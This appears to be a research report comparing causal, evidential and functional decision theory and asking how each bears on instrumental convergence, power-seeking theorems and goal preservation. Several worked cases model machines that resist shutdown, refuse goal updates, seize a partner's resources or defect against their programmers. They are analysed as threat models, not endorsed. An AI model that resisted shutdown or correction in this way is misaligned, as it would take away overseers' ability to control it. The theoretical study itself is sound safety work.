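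### Arbital's division of labor

Arbital has separate introductions to logical decision theory for economists, computer scientists and philosophers. The one for computer scientists, which lists Yudkowsky as its first editor, starts by observing that almost all decision theories use expected utility but differ over how to calculate the expectation. It cites coherence theorems as a reason for the agreement on expected utility. The *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* presents the usual formula, with P(o | a), as "widely agreed to be wrong", and replaces it first with the causal version and then with the logical one.

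This implies that coherence arguments and decision theory have different tasks. Coherence arguments are supposed to show that an agent needs utilities and probabilities, and should weight the utilities by the probabilities. Decision theory then has to specify which probabilities to use for an action the agent is only considering. Yudkowsky's fruit trades belong to the first task and *Functional Decision Theory* to the second, so he could publish both in the same year without contradicting himself. He also didn't need to pick a decision theory for the fruit trades, because the theories all agree on them.

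"Widely agreed" is a little strong, since Yudkowsky and Soares open their paper by acknowledging substantial disagreement about whether causal or evidential decision theory is better.

The introductions also point out that two theories can recommend the same action but assign it different values. One example is a kitten that people with toxoplasmosis are more likely to pet. Suppose being healthy is worth 100, being infected is worth 0, and petting the kitten adds 1. An agent thinks she has a 10% chance of being infected, but 20% of people who pet the kitten are infected. A causal agent values petting at 0.9 × 100 + 1 = 91 and not petting at 90, so she pets the kitten. According to Arbital, she makes the right choice but overestimates its value, because people who pet the kitten get only 0.8 × 100 + 1 = 81 on average.

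A wrong estimate can lead to a bad choice when the agent has more options. In one of Arbital's examples, the winnings in Newcomb's problem are subject to a 50% tax, which the agent can avoid by paying a $900 fee. If she takes both boxes, she keeps the following amounts in dollars:

| | Box B is full | Box B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| No fee | 500,500 | 500 |
| Fee | 1,000,100 | 100 |

If a causal agent thinks there is a two-thirds chance that box B is full, she expects about $667,000 if she pays the fee and $334,000 if she doesn't, so she pays it and takes both boxes. But the predictor has nearly always foreseen that she would take both, so she usually ends up with $100 when she could have had $500.

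A causal theorist can answer that she should have revised her probabilities as she noticed which way she was leaning, as Schwarz recommends for Ahmed's button. She would then have expected an empty box and saved the fee. Arbital's editors object that such revisions may never settle down. In a story Gibbard and Harper used, a man must choose between Damascus and Aleppo, and Death is waiting in whichever city he predicted the man would choose. As soon as the man leans toward one city, the other looks safer. Some causal theorists have him settle on an even chance of choosing each. He then gives himself a 50% chance of survival, so he would pay $1 for a ticket worth $10 if he lives, although Death will almost certainly find him.

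The editors expected problems of this kind to become more common with machines, because programs can read each other's code. The editors describe a program for the prisoner's dilemma that cooperates if it can prove that the other player will cooperate with it. Two copies of this program cooperate, by Löb's theorem. A causal agent would defect against this program, since its move cannot causally affect the program's, and the program would defect too.

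The reading list in the philosophers' introduction includes a page on why logical decision theory matters for "sufficiently advanced machine intelligence". The topics it lists as preparation are updateless choice, negotiation, blackmail and an agent's consistency over time; acquiring resources and resisting shutdown are not among them. This weakly suggests that Yudkowsky and his co-editors connected the choice of theory mainly with how machines would bargain, respond to threats and rewrite themselves.

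### A machine that rewrites its decision rule

The machines Omohundro describes improve their own software, which includes their decision rule. Yudkowsky and his colleagues argued that self-improvement does not always lead to the same rule. Predictions about advanced AI may therefore depend on which rule a machine started with.

Suppose a causal agent gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and will face Newcomb's problem at 9 a.m. If the predictor will scan it at 8 a.m., the rewrite can affect the prediction, so the agent makes sure it will take one box. If the predictor scanned it at 6 a.m., the agent leaves itself disposed to take both boxes, even though the predictor could have worked out from that scan how the agent would rewrite itself. Likewise, it would cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma with a copy made after 7 a.m. and defect against one made before.

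Arbital's editors call the resulting program "Son-of-CDT", where CDT stands for causal decision theory. An agent that cannot rewrite itself might use a cruder method, such as paying $100 before the predictor arrives for an assistant to stand by with a gun and threaten to shoot if the agent takes both boxes. Once the predictor has left, the agent would pay another $100 to send the assistant away.

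The rewrite does not turn a causal agent into an evidential one. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Newcomb's problem with a case in which smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Before the prediction, a causal agent would commit to taking one box, because this makes her more likely to get the million. She would refuse to commit to giving up smoking, because this would do nothing to prevent cancer.

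Soares and Fallenstein develop the argument in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2014), which they wrote at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky also worked. In one example, an agent is about to play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the cooperator gets 0. Before the copying, a causal agent would rewrite itself to cooperate, because the copy would inherit the change and each would get 2. If it misses that chance and both copies can rewrite themselves afterwards, neither does, because each believes it can't influence the other's decision, so both defect and get 1 each.

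The agent has the same preferences and maximizes expected utility both before and after the copying. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that expected-utility maximization "alone is not sufficient to determine the best available action". The best action also depends on the counterfactual, and a causal agent's counterfactual changes as events move into its past. They call the preferences and counterfactual together an "optimization target".

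Soares and Fallenstein argue that mistakes about old predictions matter even if a machine would face fewer such predictions over time, because anyone who has its original source code can create such a problem at will. They imagine a researcher who has obtained the code of a wealthy AI system. He can release a virus that will cost him and the system $150 million each unless the system pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the system will pay. After he obtains the code, but before he decides, the system can rewrite itself so that it will refuse.

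A functional system takes the opportunity to rewrite itself so that it will refuse to pay. The researcher predicts this by examining the original code and leaves the system alone. A causal system does not rewrite itself, because it regards the researcher's model of it as a separate program whose behavior it cannot affect. If it is sure that the model will decline the rewrite, it expects the virus whatever it does, and would rather lose $100 million by paying than $150 million by refusing. It would even pay $49 million to prevent someone from rewriting it to refuse.

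An agent that chooses a whole policy in advance still has this problem if it evaluates policies causally. It would resist an ordinary blackmailer who studied it after it had settled on its policy, but it would pay the one who has its original code, because it does not think its policy influences his model of it. To avoid the demand, it must also treat the model's output as depending on its own decision procedure.

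This limits what we can infer from Omohundro's claim that self-improving systems converge on a rational architecture. Soares and Fallenstein cite him as saying that intelligent systems have incentives to improve how they make decisions, but they argue that this improvement can stop before reaching a good decision rule. If they are right, a machine that starts with causal decision theory and one that starts with functional decision theory may both improve themselves for years and still respond differently to someone who has their original code. The initial decision rule would then partly persist, much as Omohundro and Bostrom expect final goals to persist.

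The argument applies only to causal agents that expect to face predictors or copies, since others have no reason to rewrite their rule. LessWrong's wiki entry on *Updateless Decision Theory* also treats self-modification as inherently risky, which is one reason it gives for wanting an AI whose plans are consistent from the start. And a rule isn't good just because an agent that follows it would keep it. Arbital's editors give the example of an agent that always picks the first option in alphabetical order, and so would always choose "alphabetical decision theory" over "causal decision theory".

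### Why the counterfactual seemed to matter for safety

Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know how to build an AI that people could trust in situations its designers had never imagined. They thought testing alone could not justify that trust. They described an evolutionary algorithm that was meant to produce an oscillating circuit but instead turned its circuit tracks into a makeshift radio, which picked up signals from nearby computers. They thought designers should be able to state exactly what choosing well means before they could be confident that a machine would choose well in an unfamiliar situation.

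They thought the counterfactual also mattered outside exotic puzzles with perfect predictors. An AI might face a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know a great deal about how it works. Suppose the payoffs are the same as before, and the programmers can predict the AI's choice with 90% accuracy and respond in kind. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 to the AI, and defecting is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2. An AI that used causal decision theory would still defect. A machine could therefore have exactly the goals its designers intended and still act badly because it used the wrong counterfactual.

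Designers might leave the problem to the machine, but this would be risky if it started with a causal rule and only partly corrected it. They could instead ask it to work out which decision theory humans would choose if they had more time to think. Soares and Fallenstein considered this a possible fallback, though it requires trusting the machine's decisions while it looks for the answer.

They also admitted that they had no finished theory. An agent using one version of updateless decision theory looks for mathematical proofs of what will happen under each policy, and it can do badly because it predicts others too well. Suppose such an agent and a human each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise both get nothing. The human reasons that the agent will predict her choice and adapt to it, so she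 writes 9. The agent predicts this and writes 1.

Soares and Fallenstein treat the counterfactual as something designers have to get right in addition to the machine's goals, and they do not claim that Omohundro's drives depend on it. Arbital's introductions separate the counterfactual from the goals in the same way.

### The case against functional decision theory

Wolfgang Schwarz refereed *Functional Decision Theory* for a philosophy journal, which rejected it, and in 2018 he published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines someone who can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1, and who knows she will never face a similar situation again. Under functional decision theory, she should refuse, because blackmailers who can predict people's choices tend not to target those who would refuse. Schwarz finds this advice insane because she is already being blackmailed and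 can no longer avoid it. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgment right from neutral premises.

Schwarz also questions whether functional agents do better. Among people who face the blackmailer's demand, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Functional agents do better only if we also count how rarely they face such demands. Schwarz thinks it reasonable to count this if we are asking what kind of agent an engineer should build, but the answer then depends on the environment. If someone punished functional agents, for example, the engineer should build another kind.

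Arbital's editors would call the punisher unfair, because his treatment of agents depends on how they decide, not just on what they are disposed to do. Another of Schwarz's examples is harder to dismiss. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, the man would probably not exist, and he would rather exist miserably than not at all. So if he follows the theory, he has children and ends up with a worse life than an agent in his position who follows causal decision theory.

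Schwarz's technical objections concern how functional agents must suppose that a mathematical function has an output it does not have. When mathematicians suppose something false in order to refute it, they accept whatever follows, including contradictions. If functional agents reasoned this way about taking both boxes, they could conclude that box B would be empty and also that it would contain a million. Schwarz also asks whether supposing a different output for one problem would change the outputs for other problems. Yudkowsky and Soares say they can borrow Joyce's representation theorem for their theory, but Schwarz doubts this because the theorem assumes that an agent's probabilities remain coherent when she supposes an act.

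In *A critique of functional decision theory*, William MacAskill (2019) argues that the theory violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who knows exactly what each of her actions will bring should choose the best result. In his example, an agent faces two open boxes. She can see a bomb in the left one, which will burn her to death if she takes that box. Taking the right one costs her $100. A highly reliable predictor, now long gone, put the bomb there because she expected the agent to take the right box, and would have left it out if she had expected the agent to take the left. Causal and evidential agents pay the $100, but MacAskill says a functional agent takes the box with the bomb.

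The functional agent compares policies. Let e be the probability that the predictor is wrong, and suppose the agent values her life at $1,000,000. If her policy is to go left even when she sees a bomb, there will usually be no bomb, and her expected loss is $1,000,000e. Going right when she sees one costs about $100. Going left is therefore the better policy if the predictor is wrong less than once in 10,000 times. The argument is sound as a comparison of policies, but an agent who is already looking at the bomb would find little comfort in it.

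Defenders of functional decision theory reply that MacAskill's principle of Guaranteed Payoffs rules out deals that nearly everyone would want to make. Suppose a predictor offers a bet on a fair coin in which the agent wins $2 or loses $1, but the predictor will pay only people who would pay if they lost. The bet is worth $0.50 on average to someone who would pay. An agent who follows Guaranteed Payoffs would refuse to pay after losing, because by then she could be certain that paying would only cost her a dollar. The predictor knows this, so it pays her nothing when she wins.

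Whether or not Schwarz and MacAskill are right, engineers could build a machine that follows either functional or causal decision theory, and it might be hard to tell which from its behavior. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests thinking of functional decision theory's advice as a way of cooperating with one's past self. On this view, the recommendations stay the same but no longer require a new theory of rational choice.

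Schwarz would get similar behavior by changing the agent's goals. A vengeful causal agent refuses to pay a blackmailer because she would rather see him suffer, and one who cares about her twin cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma. Schwarz says that to design an agent that would do well in a world like ours, he would build a causal agent who cares what happens to others. Omohundro and Bostrom also change the agent's goals when they let a machine adopt retribution or promise-keeping as a goal. Yudkowsky and Soares instead change the decision rule, and claim that a functional agent needs no binding commitments.

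## Which counterfactual the formal models of instrumental convergence build in

Someone arguing informally about AI drives can leave out how outcomes depend on actions, but a mathematical model needs a function from actions to outcomes. Researchers have built several such models to test Omohundro's and Bostrom's claims. The function usually fits causal, evidential and functional decision theory equally well, because the simplest models contain nothing that predicts or copies the agent.

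### Regions and resources

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models a universe divided into regions, each in some state. At every step, the agent distributes its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. Its resources limit which actions it can take, and those actions may use up resources or produce more. Its utility is the sum of the utilities it assigns to the regions' final states.

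The agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility for it. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove that every optimal strategy still takes resources from such a region if the agent can extract them without any lasting loss and use them to do better elsewhere than it could without them. A strategy that takes nothing from the region gives up those gains and gains nothing in return, because the region contributes the same utility whatever happens to it. The result still holds if the agent cares a little about the region, as long as the gains elsewhere exceed the most it could lose there.

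They illustrate this with a universe made of bits. The agent wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. It can burn a 0 or a 1, which destroys the bit and yields one unit of energy, and it can use a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Suppose each region has four bits, and the agent cares about two regions that contain only 0s. Using only those regions, it can burn four bits to convert the other four, leaving four 1s. If it first burns all four bits in a region it doesn't care about, it can end up with six. An agent that cared about that region would also change it, converting or burning almost every 0 there.

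The counterfactual enters in the function that gives a region's next state,

next state of region i = T_i(action in i, present state of i).

The model has no probabilities, so each strategy leads to exactly one history, and the agent picks a strategy whose history has the highest utility. All strategies start from the same initial state. As with the table in Omohundro's formula, what the agent would do in Newcomb's problem depends on how someone fills in the function. The model allows the contents of box B to be part of the initial state, in which case the agent takes both boxes. It also allows the function to assign $1,000,000 to taking one box and $1,000 to taking both, in which case the agent takes one.

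Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their model separates the agent from its environment, an assumption they call standard but unsatisfactory. They can include other agents only by assuming that their agent has some general method for predicting the outcomes of its actions, even in regions where others live. This leaves out the question that decision theories disagree about, which is what to predict when the other agents have already responded to a forecast of the action.

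They almost certainly knew about the problem. Two years earlier, Soares and Fallenstein had argued that expected-utility maximization does not by itself determine the best action, and the 2016 paper credits Fallenstein with the core idea of its model. Soares evidently thought he could demonstrate the drive to acquire resources without first settling which counterfactual to use. That is some evidence for the irrelevance hypothesis, though only for worlds as simple as the one in the model.

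### Power in Markov decision processes

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) models the agent's environment as a Markov decision process, the standard setting for reinforcement learning. The process has a set of states, a set of actions and a transition function T(s, a), which gives the probability of each possible next state when the agent takes action a in state s. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to each state, and an optimal policy earns the highest expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ.

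They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve its goals from there, across many possible reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the expected total reward under an optimal policy that starts in s, and the average is over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for already being in s, because the agent can no longer influence it. The factor in front keeps the measure finite as γ approaches 1. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, a state the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can either stay in a state or move permanently to one other, the first state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

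Turner and colleagues prove that, in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open. For example, suppose a robot cares only about where it permanently ends up, and it can either let itself be switched off or stay on and choose among three other permanent states. If a reward function ranks being switched off highest, swapping the reward for being switched off with the reward for any of the other three states produces a reward function that favors staying on. Being switched off is therefore best in a quarter of the ways to assign four different rewards to the four states.

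The models build in the counterfactual through T(s, a). An evidential agent conditions on being in s and doing a. Because she already knows the state, her action gives her information about what will happen next only through its effects, so her conditional probabilities match T(s, a). A causal agent holds s fixed and imagines changing the action, which gives the same probabilities.

A functional agent supposes that her decision procedure outputs a whenever she is in s, including on later visits. The procedure affects the world only through her actions, so she too uses T(s, a). Her assumption about later visits makes no difference, because every Markov decision process of this kind has a policy that is optimal from all its states at once. An agent who chooses a whole policy in advance therefore does as well as one who chooses afresh at each step, and they act alike except when there are ties.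 They can act differently in Parfit's hitchhiker case because the driver responds to what the hitchhiker would do later, which is impossible in a Markov decision process, where an action has no effect until the agent takes it.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) treats the agent as part of its world and traces Newcomb-like problems to worlds with "several approximately you-shaped pieces" in them. A Markov decision process, by contrast, has one agent, which stands outside the world and supplies the action, the second input to the transition function T.

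T need not describe causes. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* that the usual version of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor forecasts the agent's action with a fixed accuracy, can be an ordinary Markov decision process. T then reflects the predictor's accuracy, and the optimal policy takes one box. A causal decision theorist would instead include the contents of box B in the state. The theorem about power applies to any transition function with the right symmetries, but two decision theories might describe the same situation with different functions, and only one of those functions might have the symmetries.

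*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a later generalization that drops the Markov setting and the assumption that the agent chooses optimally. It requires the agent to be retargetable, meaning that changing a parameter such as its reward function can redirect it toward other outcomes. One theorem covers all decision-making that depends on the expected utility of outcomes. This includes causal, evidential and functional agents, so the tendency to seek power is not specific to causal agents. These agents could still disagree about which outcomes an action would lead to, and so about which action offers more power.

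### Randomly chosen desires

Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, makes the counterfactual an explicit variable. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and asks what she would probably do if we knew nothing about her desires. Let D(W) measure how well a possible world W satisfies them. The expected utility of an act A is then

Σ D(W) × P_A(W),

where P_A is Sia's probability function on the supposition that she does A. Gallow notes that evidential, causal and functional decision theory all use a formula of this form and differ in how they interpret P_A.

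He models our ignorance by sampling Sia's desires at random. Every world has the same expected value for her, she is as likely to value it above that average as equally far below, and how much she values one world tells us nothing about how much she values another. He then proves that, for any two acts, she is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If we measure desires from their average, the difference between the acts' expected utilities is

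Σ [P_A(W) − P_B(W)] × D(W).

Reversing the sign of every desire reverses this difference, and the reversed desires are just as probable. The proof works for any P_A and P_B, so it covers all three decision theories, even if a predictor is present.

This result counts against Bostrom's thesis, but it does not mean that Sia is equally likely to choose any act from a longer list. Gallow finds that she is biased toward acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve her desires, and acts that give her more choices later. He argues that none of these is a general bias toward survival, resources, technology or greater intelligence, and that together they only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

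The bias against chance arises because an uncertain act's expected utility averages the agent's desires over many worlds, and so tends to be middling. A certain act's value depends on only one world, so it is more often either the best or the worst option. Gallow proves this for normally distributed desires. Certainty is measured here by the square root of the sum of the squares of P_A's probabilities, so the choice of counterfactual can affect the result.

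For example, suppose Sia faces Newcomb's problem with the extra option of walking away with nothing, and has random desires about each combination of choice and winnings. An evidential or functional Sia is nearly certain of the result of every option, and she walks away about 33% of the time. A causal Sia who thinks box B is equally likely to be full or empty is much less certain what she would get by taking one box or both, and she walks away about 37% of the time. The bias has the same direction in each case but is larger for the causal Sia.

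Gallow's argument for desire preservation also assumes that Sia's later choice will follow the desires she has at that time. She will pick either a or b, and can first adopt new desires that would make her pick a. If she keeps her present desires, she will get whichever option she now likes better. Suppose her values for the three possible results (a with the old desires, b with the old desires, and a with the new ones) are independent draws from the same distribution. Changing her desires then gives the best result only a third of the time, so she keeps them two-thirds of the time.

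This assumes that the new desires would control her later choice. If she could change her desires and still carry out a plan to pick b, two results would be possible whether or not she changed them, and the bias would disappear. An agent that always kept to its policies would therefore have less reason to protect its goals, though it is unclear whether a commitment to a plan could outlast the desires that made the plan attractive.

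The bias toward more choices is easiest to see in a game where Sia can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's. If there are five prizes, each equally likely to be her favorite, she takes the first only a fifth of the time. This bias is different from a desire to survive, since it may lead her to value options that endanger her. In another of Gallow's examples, she can end the game safely or play a round of Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. He expects her to play because playing opens up more possible plans.

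### Paying to stay ignorant

Gallow introduces a Newcomb-like problem when he turns to sequences of decisions. Sia wants only paperclips. A predictor who is never wrong has analyzed her program. If he predicted that she would hand over one paperclip at the second stage, he has already given her 100. At the first stage, she can give up 90 paperclips to avoid learning his prediction; otherwise, he tells her.

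If Sia is an evidential agent, she hands over the paperclip only if she hasn't learned the prediction. Her choice depends on what she knows, as in the version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can look into box B. In the standard terminology, a sophisticated chooser works out what she will do later and plans around it, so she gives up the 90 to avoid learning the prediction. A resolute chooser can learn the prediction and still hand over the paperclip as planned.

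| Sia's way of choosing | Pays 90 for ignorance | Hands over one | Final paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential, sophisticated | yes | yes | 9 |
| Evidential, resolute | no | yes | 99 |
| Causal, sophisticated or resolute | no | no | 0 |
| Functional | no | yes | 99 |

Gallow makes Sia evidential but remarks that he could make the same points about a causal agent. He would need a different example, because a causal Sia regards the prediction as fixed throughout. Whether she is sophisticated or resolute, she never gives anything up to stay ignorant and never hands over a paperclip. Sophisticated and resolute causal agents do choose differently in other problems, such as Parfit's hitchhiker.

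A commenter on Gallow's draft *Instrumental Convergence?* objected that the Newcomb-like problem was a distraction, since convergence "will show up regardless of the exact decision theory" an agent uses. The commenter proposed a model without such problems, in which the world consists of 1,000 numbers that change over a million steps and the agent has a random utility function over the whole history. The agent can edit the numbers directly or improve its technology, which makes later edits more powerful. The commenter thought it clear that most such agents would improve their technology early on.

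Gallow replied that he had used Newcomb's problem to explain the difference between sophisticated and resolute choice, not because he assumed Sia would face it. He said that this difference affects how she will choose. He also saw two opposing biases in the proposed model. More plans might begin with improving technology, which would favor improving it, but those plans might leave more to chance, which would count against improving it. He did not know which bias would be stronger.

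His distinction matters less in the commenter's model than this reply suggests. Nothing in the model predicts Sia's choices or changes her desires. If she works backward from her last choice, she finds the same plan she would have chosen by comparing whole plans at the start, so a sophisticated Sia and a resolute one act alike. The same reasoning applies to Russian roulette, although Gallow thinks a sophisticated Sia would play it safe more often than a resolute one. The distinction matters only when something responds to her policy or when her desires might change.

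The commenter then argued that Gallow's proof compares only pairs of complete plans. It shows that a particular series of a million small edits is as likely to be preferred as a particular series that begins by improving technology. Most optimal plans could still begin by improving technology, because an optimal plan is the best of an enormous number. To remove both of Gallow's opposing biases, the commenter made the world predictable and gave the agent the same number of actions whether or not it improved its technology. The only remaining difference was that, with better technology, an edit could change a number by 0.1 instead of 0.01.

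This is a good reply if the agent values similar histories similarly, because larger edits then let it search a wider range of histories. But the reply fails under Gallow's own assumptions. If Sia's desires about each history are independent and every plan leads to a different history, then each first step leads to equally many histories that could be Sia's favorite, and reaching a wider range is no advantage. Another commenter criticized this independence assumption, arguing that an agent with real goals would value similar worlds similarly. The disagreement about convergence is therefore mainly about how to sample goals, and the commenter was right that it does not depend on the choice between causal, evidential and functional decision theory, at least where nothing in the world predicts the agent.

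### When the environment responds to the policy

Bell and colleagues study worlds in which that condition fails, using the example of a self-driving car. If the car chooses at random each day whether to drive cautiously or aggressively, other drivers can't tell which it will do, and it is safer on the days it drives cautiously. But once people know that cars of this type always drive cautiously, they cut in front of them more often. The outcome therefore depends on the car's policy as well as on what it does at a given moment.

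To represent this, Bell and colleagues replace the transition function T(s, a) with T(s, a, π), where π is the agent's policy, and let rewards depend on the policy in the same way. Their version of Newcomb's problem has smaller stakes. If the agent takes one box with probability q, the predictor fills box B with probability q. Taking one box then yields an average of 10q, and taking both yields 10q + 5. Taking both is always worth 5 more for a given policy, yet the policy as a whole earns

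q × 10q + (1 − q) × (10q + 5) = 5 + 5q,

which is highest when the agent always takes one box.

Many reinforcement learning systems estimate the value of each action from past rewards and come to favor the action with the highest estimate. Bell and colleagues prove that if such a system settles on a policy, and its estimates are accurate in the limit, the policy must be ratifiable, meaning that every action the policy takes is optimal given that the agent follows that policy. In their Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes. A system that keeps trying both options can therefore settle only on a policy that earns 5, when it could have earned 10.

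The same system would learn to take one box if the predictor forecast each action with 99% accuracy, because it would earn more when it took one box. It has no built-in assumption about whether its choices cause the contents of the box. It behaves like a causal agent when the predictor responds to its general policy, and like an evidential agent when the predictor foresees its individual actions. Bell and colleagues also cite earlier work on systems that assign values directly to policies, which usually come to choose the policy with the highest evidential expected utility. So we can't tell which kind of expected utility a machine maximizes just from knowing that it learned by maximizing reward.

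Some learning systems never converge on a policy. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A system that nearly always takes the action with the highest estimated value cannot adopt this policy, so its policy keeps changing.

An environment can also respond to what an agent would have done if its history had been different. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an environment that simulates the agent after each action. The environment gives a reward of 1 if the agent would have taken the same action had all its past rewards been zero, and −1 otherwise. An ordinary Markov decision process cannot include this test, because its states and actions record only what has happened.

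*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) claims that causal and evidential agents both misrepresent the causal structure of Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist would disagree, because her model correctly treats the contents of the box as unaffected by her choice.

The person or system that assigns the rewards can matter too. Oesterheld (2019), in *Approval-directed Agency and the Decision Theory of Newcomb-like Problems*, considers an agent that tries to get the highest score from an overseer, who scores each action by its expected utility. The agent uses a decision theory to choose how to get a high score, and the overseer uses one to calculate the score. Oesterheld shows that which of the two describes the agent's behavior depends on the situation.

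These results limit how far the theorems about power extend. Turner and colleagues hoped that later work would carry their conclusions over from optimal policies to the policies that machines learn. But in an environment that responds to the policy, learning may lead away from the optimal policy even with unlimited experience. The optimal policy may also have to be random, as in Death in Damascus, while the theorems consider only policies that assign one definite action to each state. Anyone trying to prove that machines seek power in such an environment would first have to specify whether they meant the optimal policy or the learned one.

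## What happens to each drive when the decision rule is changed

The theorems about power mostly leave out worlds that respond to an agent's policy. Small worked cases can include such worlds, keeping a machine's goal and surroundings the same and changing only its decision rule. The cases below are this report's own unless an author is named. The machine's utility is the number of paperclips it gets.

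### Staying switched on

A paperclip maker will produce 100 clips if it keeps running, but there is a 30% chance that the power will fail before it has made any. It can trade one clip for a battery that would keep it running. The expected total is 0.7 × 100 = 70 clips without the battery and 99 with it. Buying the battery does not affect whether the power fails or provide evidence about it, and nobody has predicted whether the machine will buy it. Machines that use causal, evidential or functional decision theory therefore all use the same 30% and buy the battery.

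Now suppose that buying a battery does provide evidence about the power supply. Machines built for regions with a poor supply tend to be cautious, which makes them buy batteries, and only 0.5% of the machines without a battery lose power. An evidential machine that does not know its region expects 99.5 clips without a battery and 99 with one, so it does not buy one. Causal and functional machines still put the risk of losing power at 30%, so they buy one.

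This case has the same structure as the smoking lesion problem, with a battery in place of the cigarette. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that the philosopher Ellery Eells offered evidential agents a way to avoid the problem, known as the tickle defense. An agent who already feels the urge to smoke learns nothing more about her health by smoking. Likewise, a machine that could inspect its own tendency toward caution would know roughly how reliable its power was before it chose, and all three rules would then lead to the same choice. The evidential exception therefore applies only to a machine that knows rather little about itself.

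A change in the setting can matter more than a change of rule. Bostrom thinks goal preservation is in a sense more fundamental than survival, because software that can switch bodies or copy itself need not care much about any particular implementation. If a backup elsewhere is certain to make the same 100 clips, the battery adds nothing, so all three machines save the clip.

### A partner who forecasts the machine

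Suppose a partner will pool its resources with the machine's only if it predicts that the machine will honor their deal. The prediction is right 95% of the time, whether the machine would honor the deal or seize the whole pool. The machine gets 70 clips if it honors the deal, 99 if it seizes the pool, and none if there is no deal.

A causal machine that has seen the pool seizes it, because 99 is more than 70. An evidential machine does the same, because it already knows the pool is there.

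Evidential and causal machines choose differently if the partner has already made its prediction but the machine must commit to a choice before learning the result. An evidential machine expects 0.95 × 70 = 66.5 clips from honoring the deal and 0.05 × 99 = 4.95 from seizing, so it honors the deal. A causal machine that assigns probability r to the pool being there compares 70r with 99r, so it still plans to seize.

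A functional machine chooses a policy for what to do if it sees the pool. The policy of honoring earns 66.5 clips on average and the policy of seizing earns 4.95, so it honors the deal both before and after it sees the pool. If the partner's accuracy is p, honoring is the better policy when

70p > 99(1 − p),

which means that p must exceed 99/169, or about 59%.

A single accuracy figure is enough here only because the partner recognizes both kinds of machine equally well. More generally, let h be the chance that the partner pools with a machine that would honor the deal, and s the chance that it pools with one that would seize. Honoring has an expected payoff of 70h and seizing 99s, so a functional machine honors the deal only if h is more than about 1.41 times s. If the partner trusts everybody, h = s = 1, so a functional machine robs it, as a causal machine would.

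A functional machine's choice also depends on how the partner predicts it. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) observes that in Newcomb's problem, the agent's decision function is an input to the predictor's. Suppose the partner instead bases its prediction on the name of the machine's manufacturer and is right just as often. A functional machine regards that match as a mere correlation, like the one between smoking and cancer, and plans to seize. An evidential machine that has not seen the pool still honors the deal, because it needs only a correlation.

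Ordinary enforcement removes the disagreement between the rules. If seizing carried a risk c of losing everything, it would be worth 99(1 − c) to a machine that had seen the pool. Once c exceeded about 29%, that would be less than 70, and every rule would recommend honoring the deal. The choice of rule matters when a machine can safely break its word but somebody has foreseen whether it will.

Self-preservation can change in the same way. Suppose the operators start a machine only if they predict, again with 95% accuracy, that it will let them switch it off after 60 clips. If it resists, it will make 100. Causal and evidential machines resist once they are running. A functional machine compares the 57 clips it can expect from complying (0.95 × 60) with the 5 it can expect from resisting (0.05 × 100), and lets the operators switch it off. It would do so whenever their accuracy exceeded 62.5%.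 If Omohundro's chess robot were functional and faced these operators, it would have to consider that they rarely start robots that resist being unplugged, so such robots rarely play chess.

### Rewriting the goal instead

If a technician proposes an update that would make the paperclip maker produce staples instead, accepting it means 0 clips and refusing it means 100, so all three machines refuse.

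The partner with the pool gives them a reason to be more flexible. Suppose the machine can add a final goal of honoring its deals, strong enough to outweigh the 29 clips it would gain by seizing, and the partner can detect this. What each machine does depends on when it gets the chance:

| Chance to rewrite the goal | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the partner's prediction | Rewrites | Rewrites | Keeps its goal |
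| After the prediction, before seeing the pool | Keeps its goal | Rewrites | Keeps its goal |
| After seeing the pool | Keeps its goal | Keeps its goal | Keeps its goal |

A causal machine would seize the pool, and the partner would probably foresee this, so the machine raises its expected winnings from 4.95 clips to 66.5 if it rewrites its goal before the prediction. After the prediction, a new goal can no longer help create the pool and would only stop the machine from taking the extra 29 clips, so the machine keeps its original goal.

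An evidential machine rewrites its goal even at that late stage, provided the partner's forecast took such changes into account, because the rewrite is evidence that the partner predicted the machine would honor the deal. Merely intending to honor the deal would not be enough, because the machine knows it would abandon that intention on seeing the pool.

A machine that uses functional decision theory would honor the deal without a new goal. If the partner can tell that it would, adding the goal achieves nothing, and any resources used to install it are wasted. Goal preservation therefore has fewer exceptions under functional decision theory than under the other two theories, though it still has some, such as saving storage space or reassuring a partner who can read the machine's goals but not its decision procedure.

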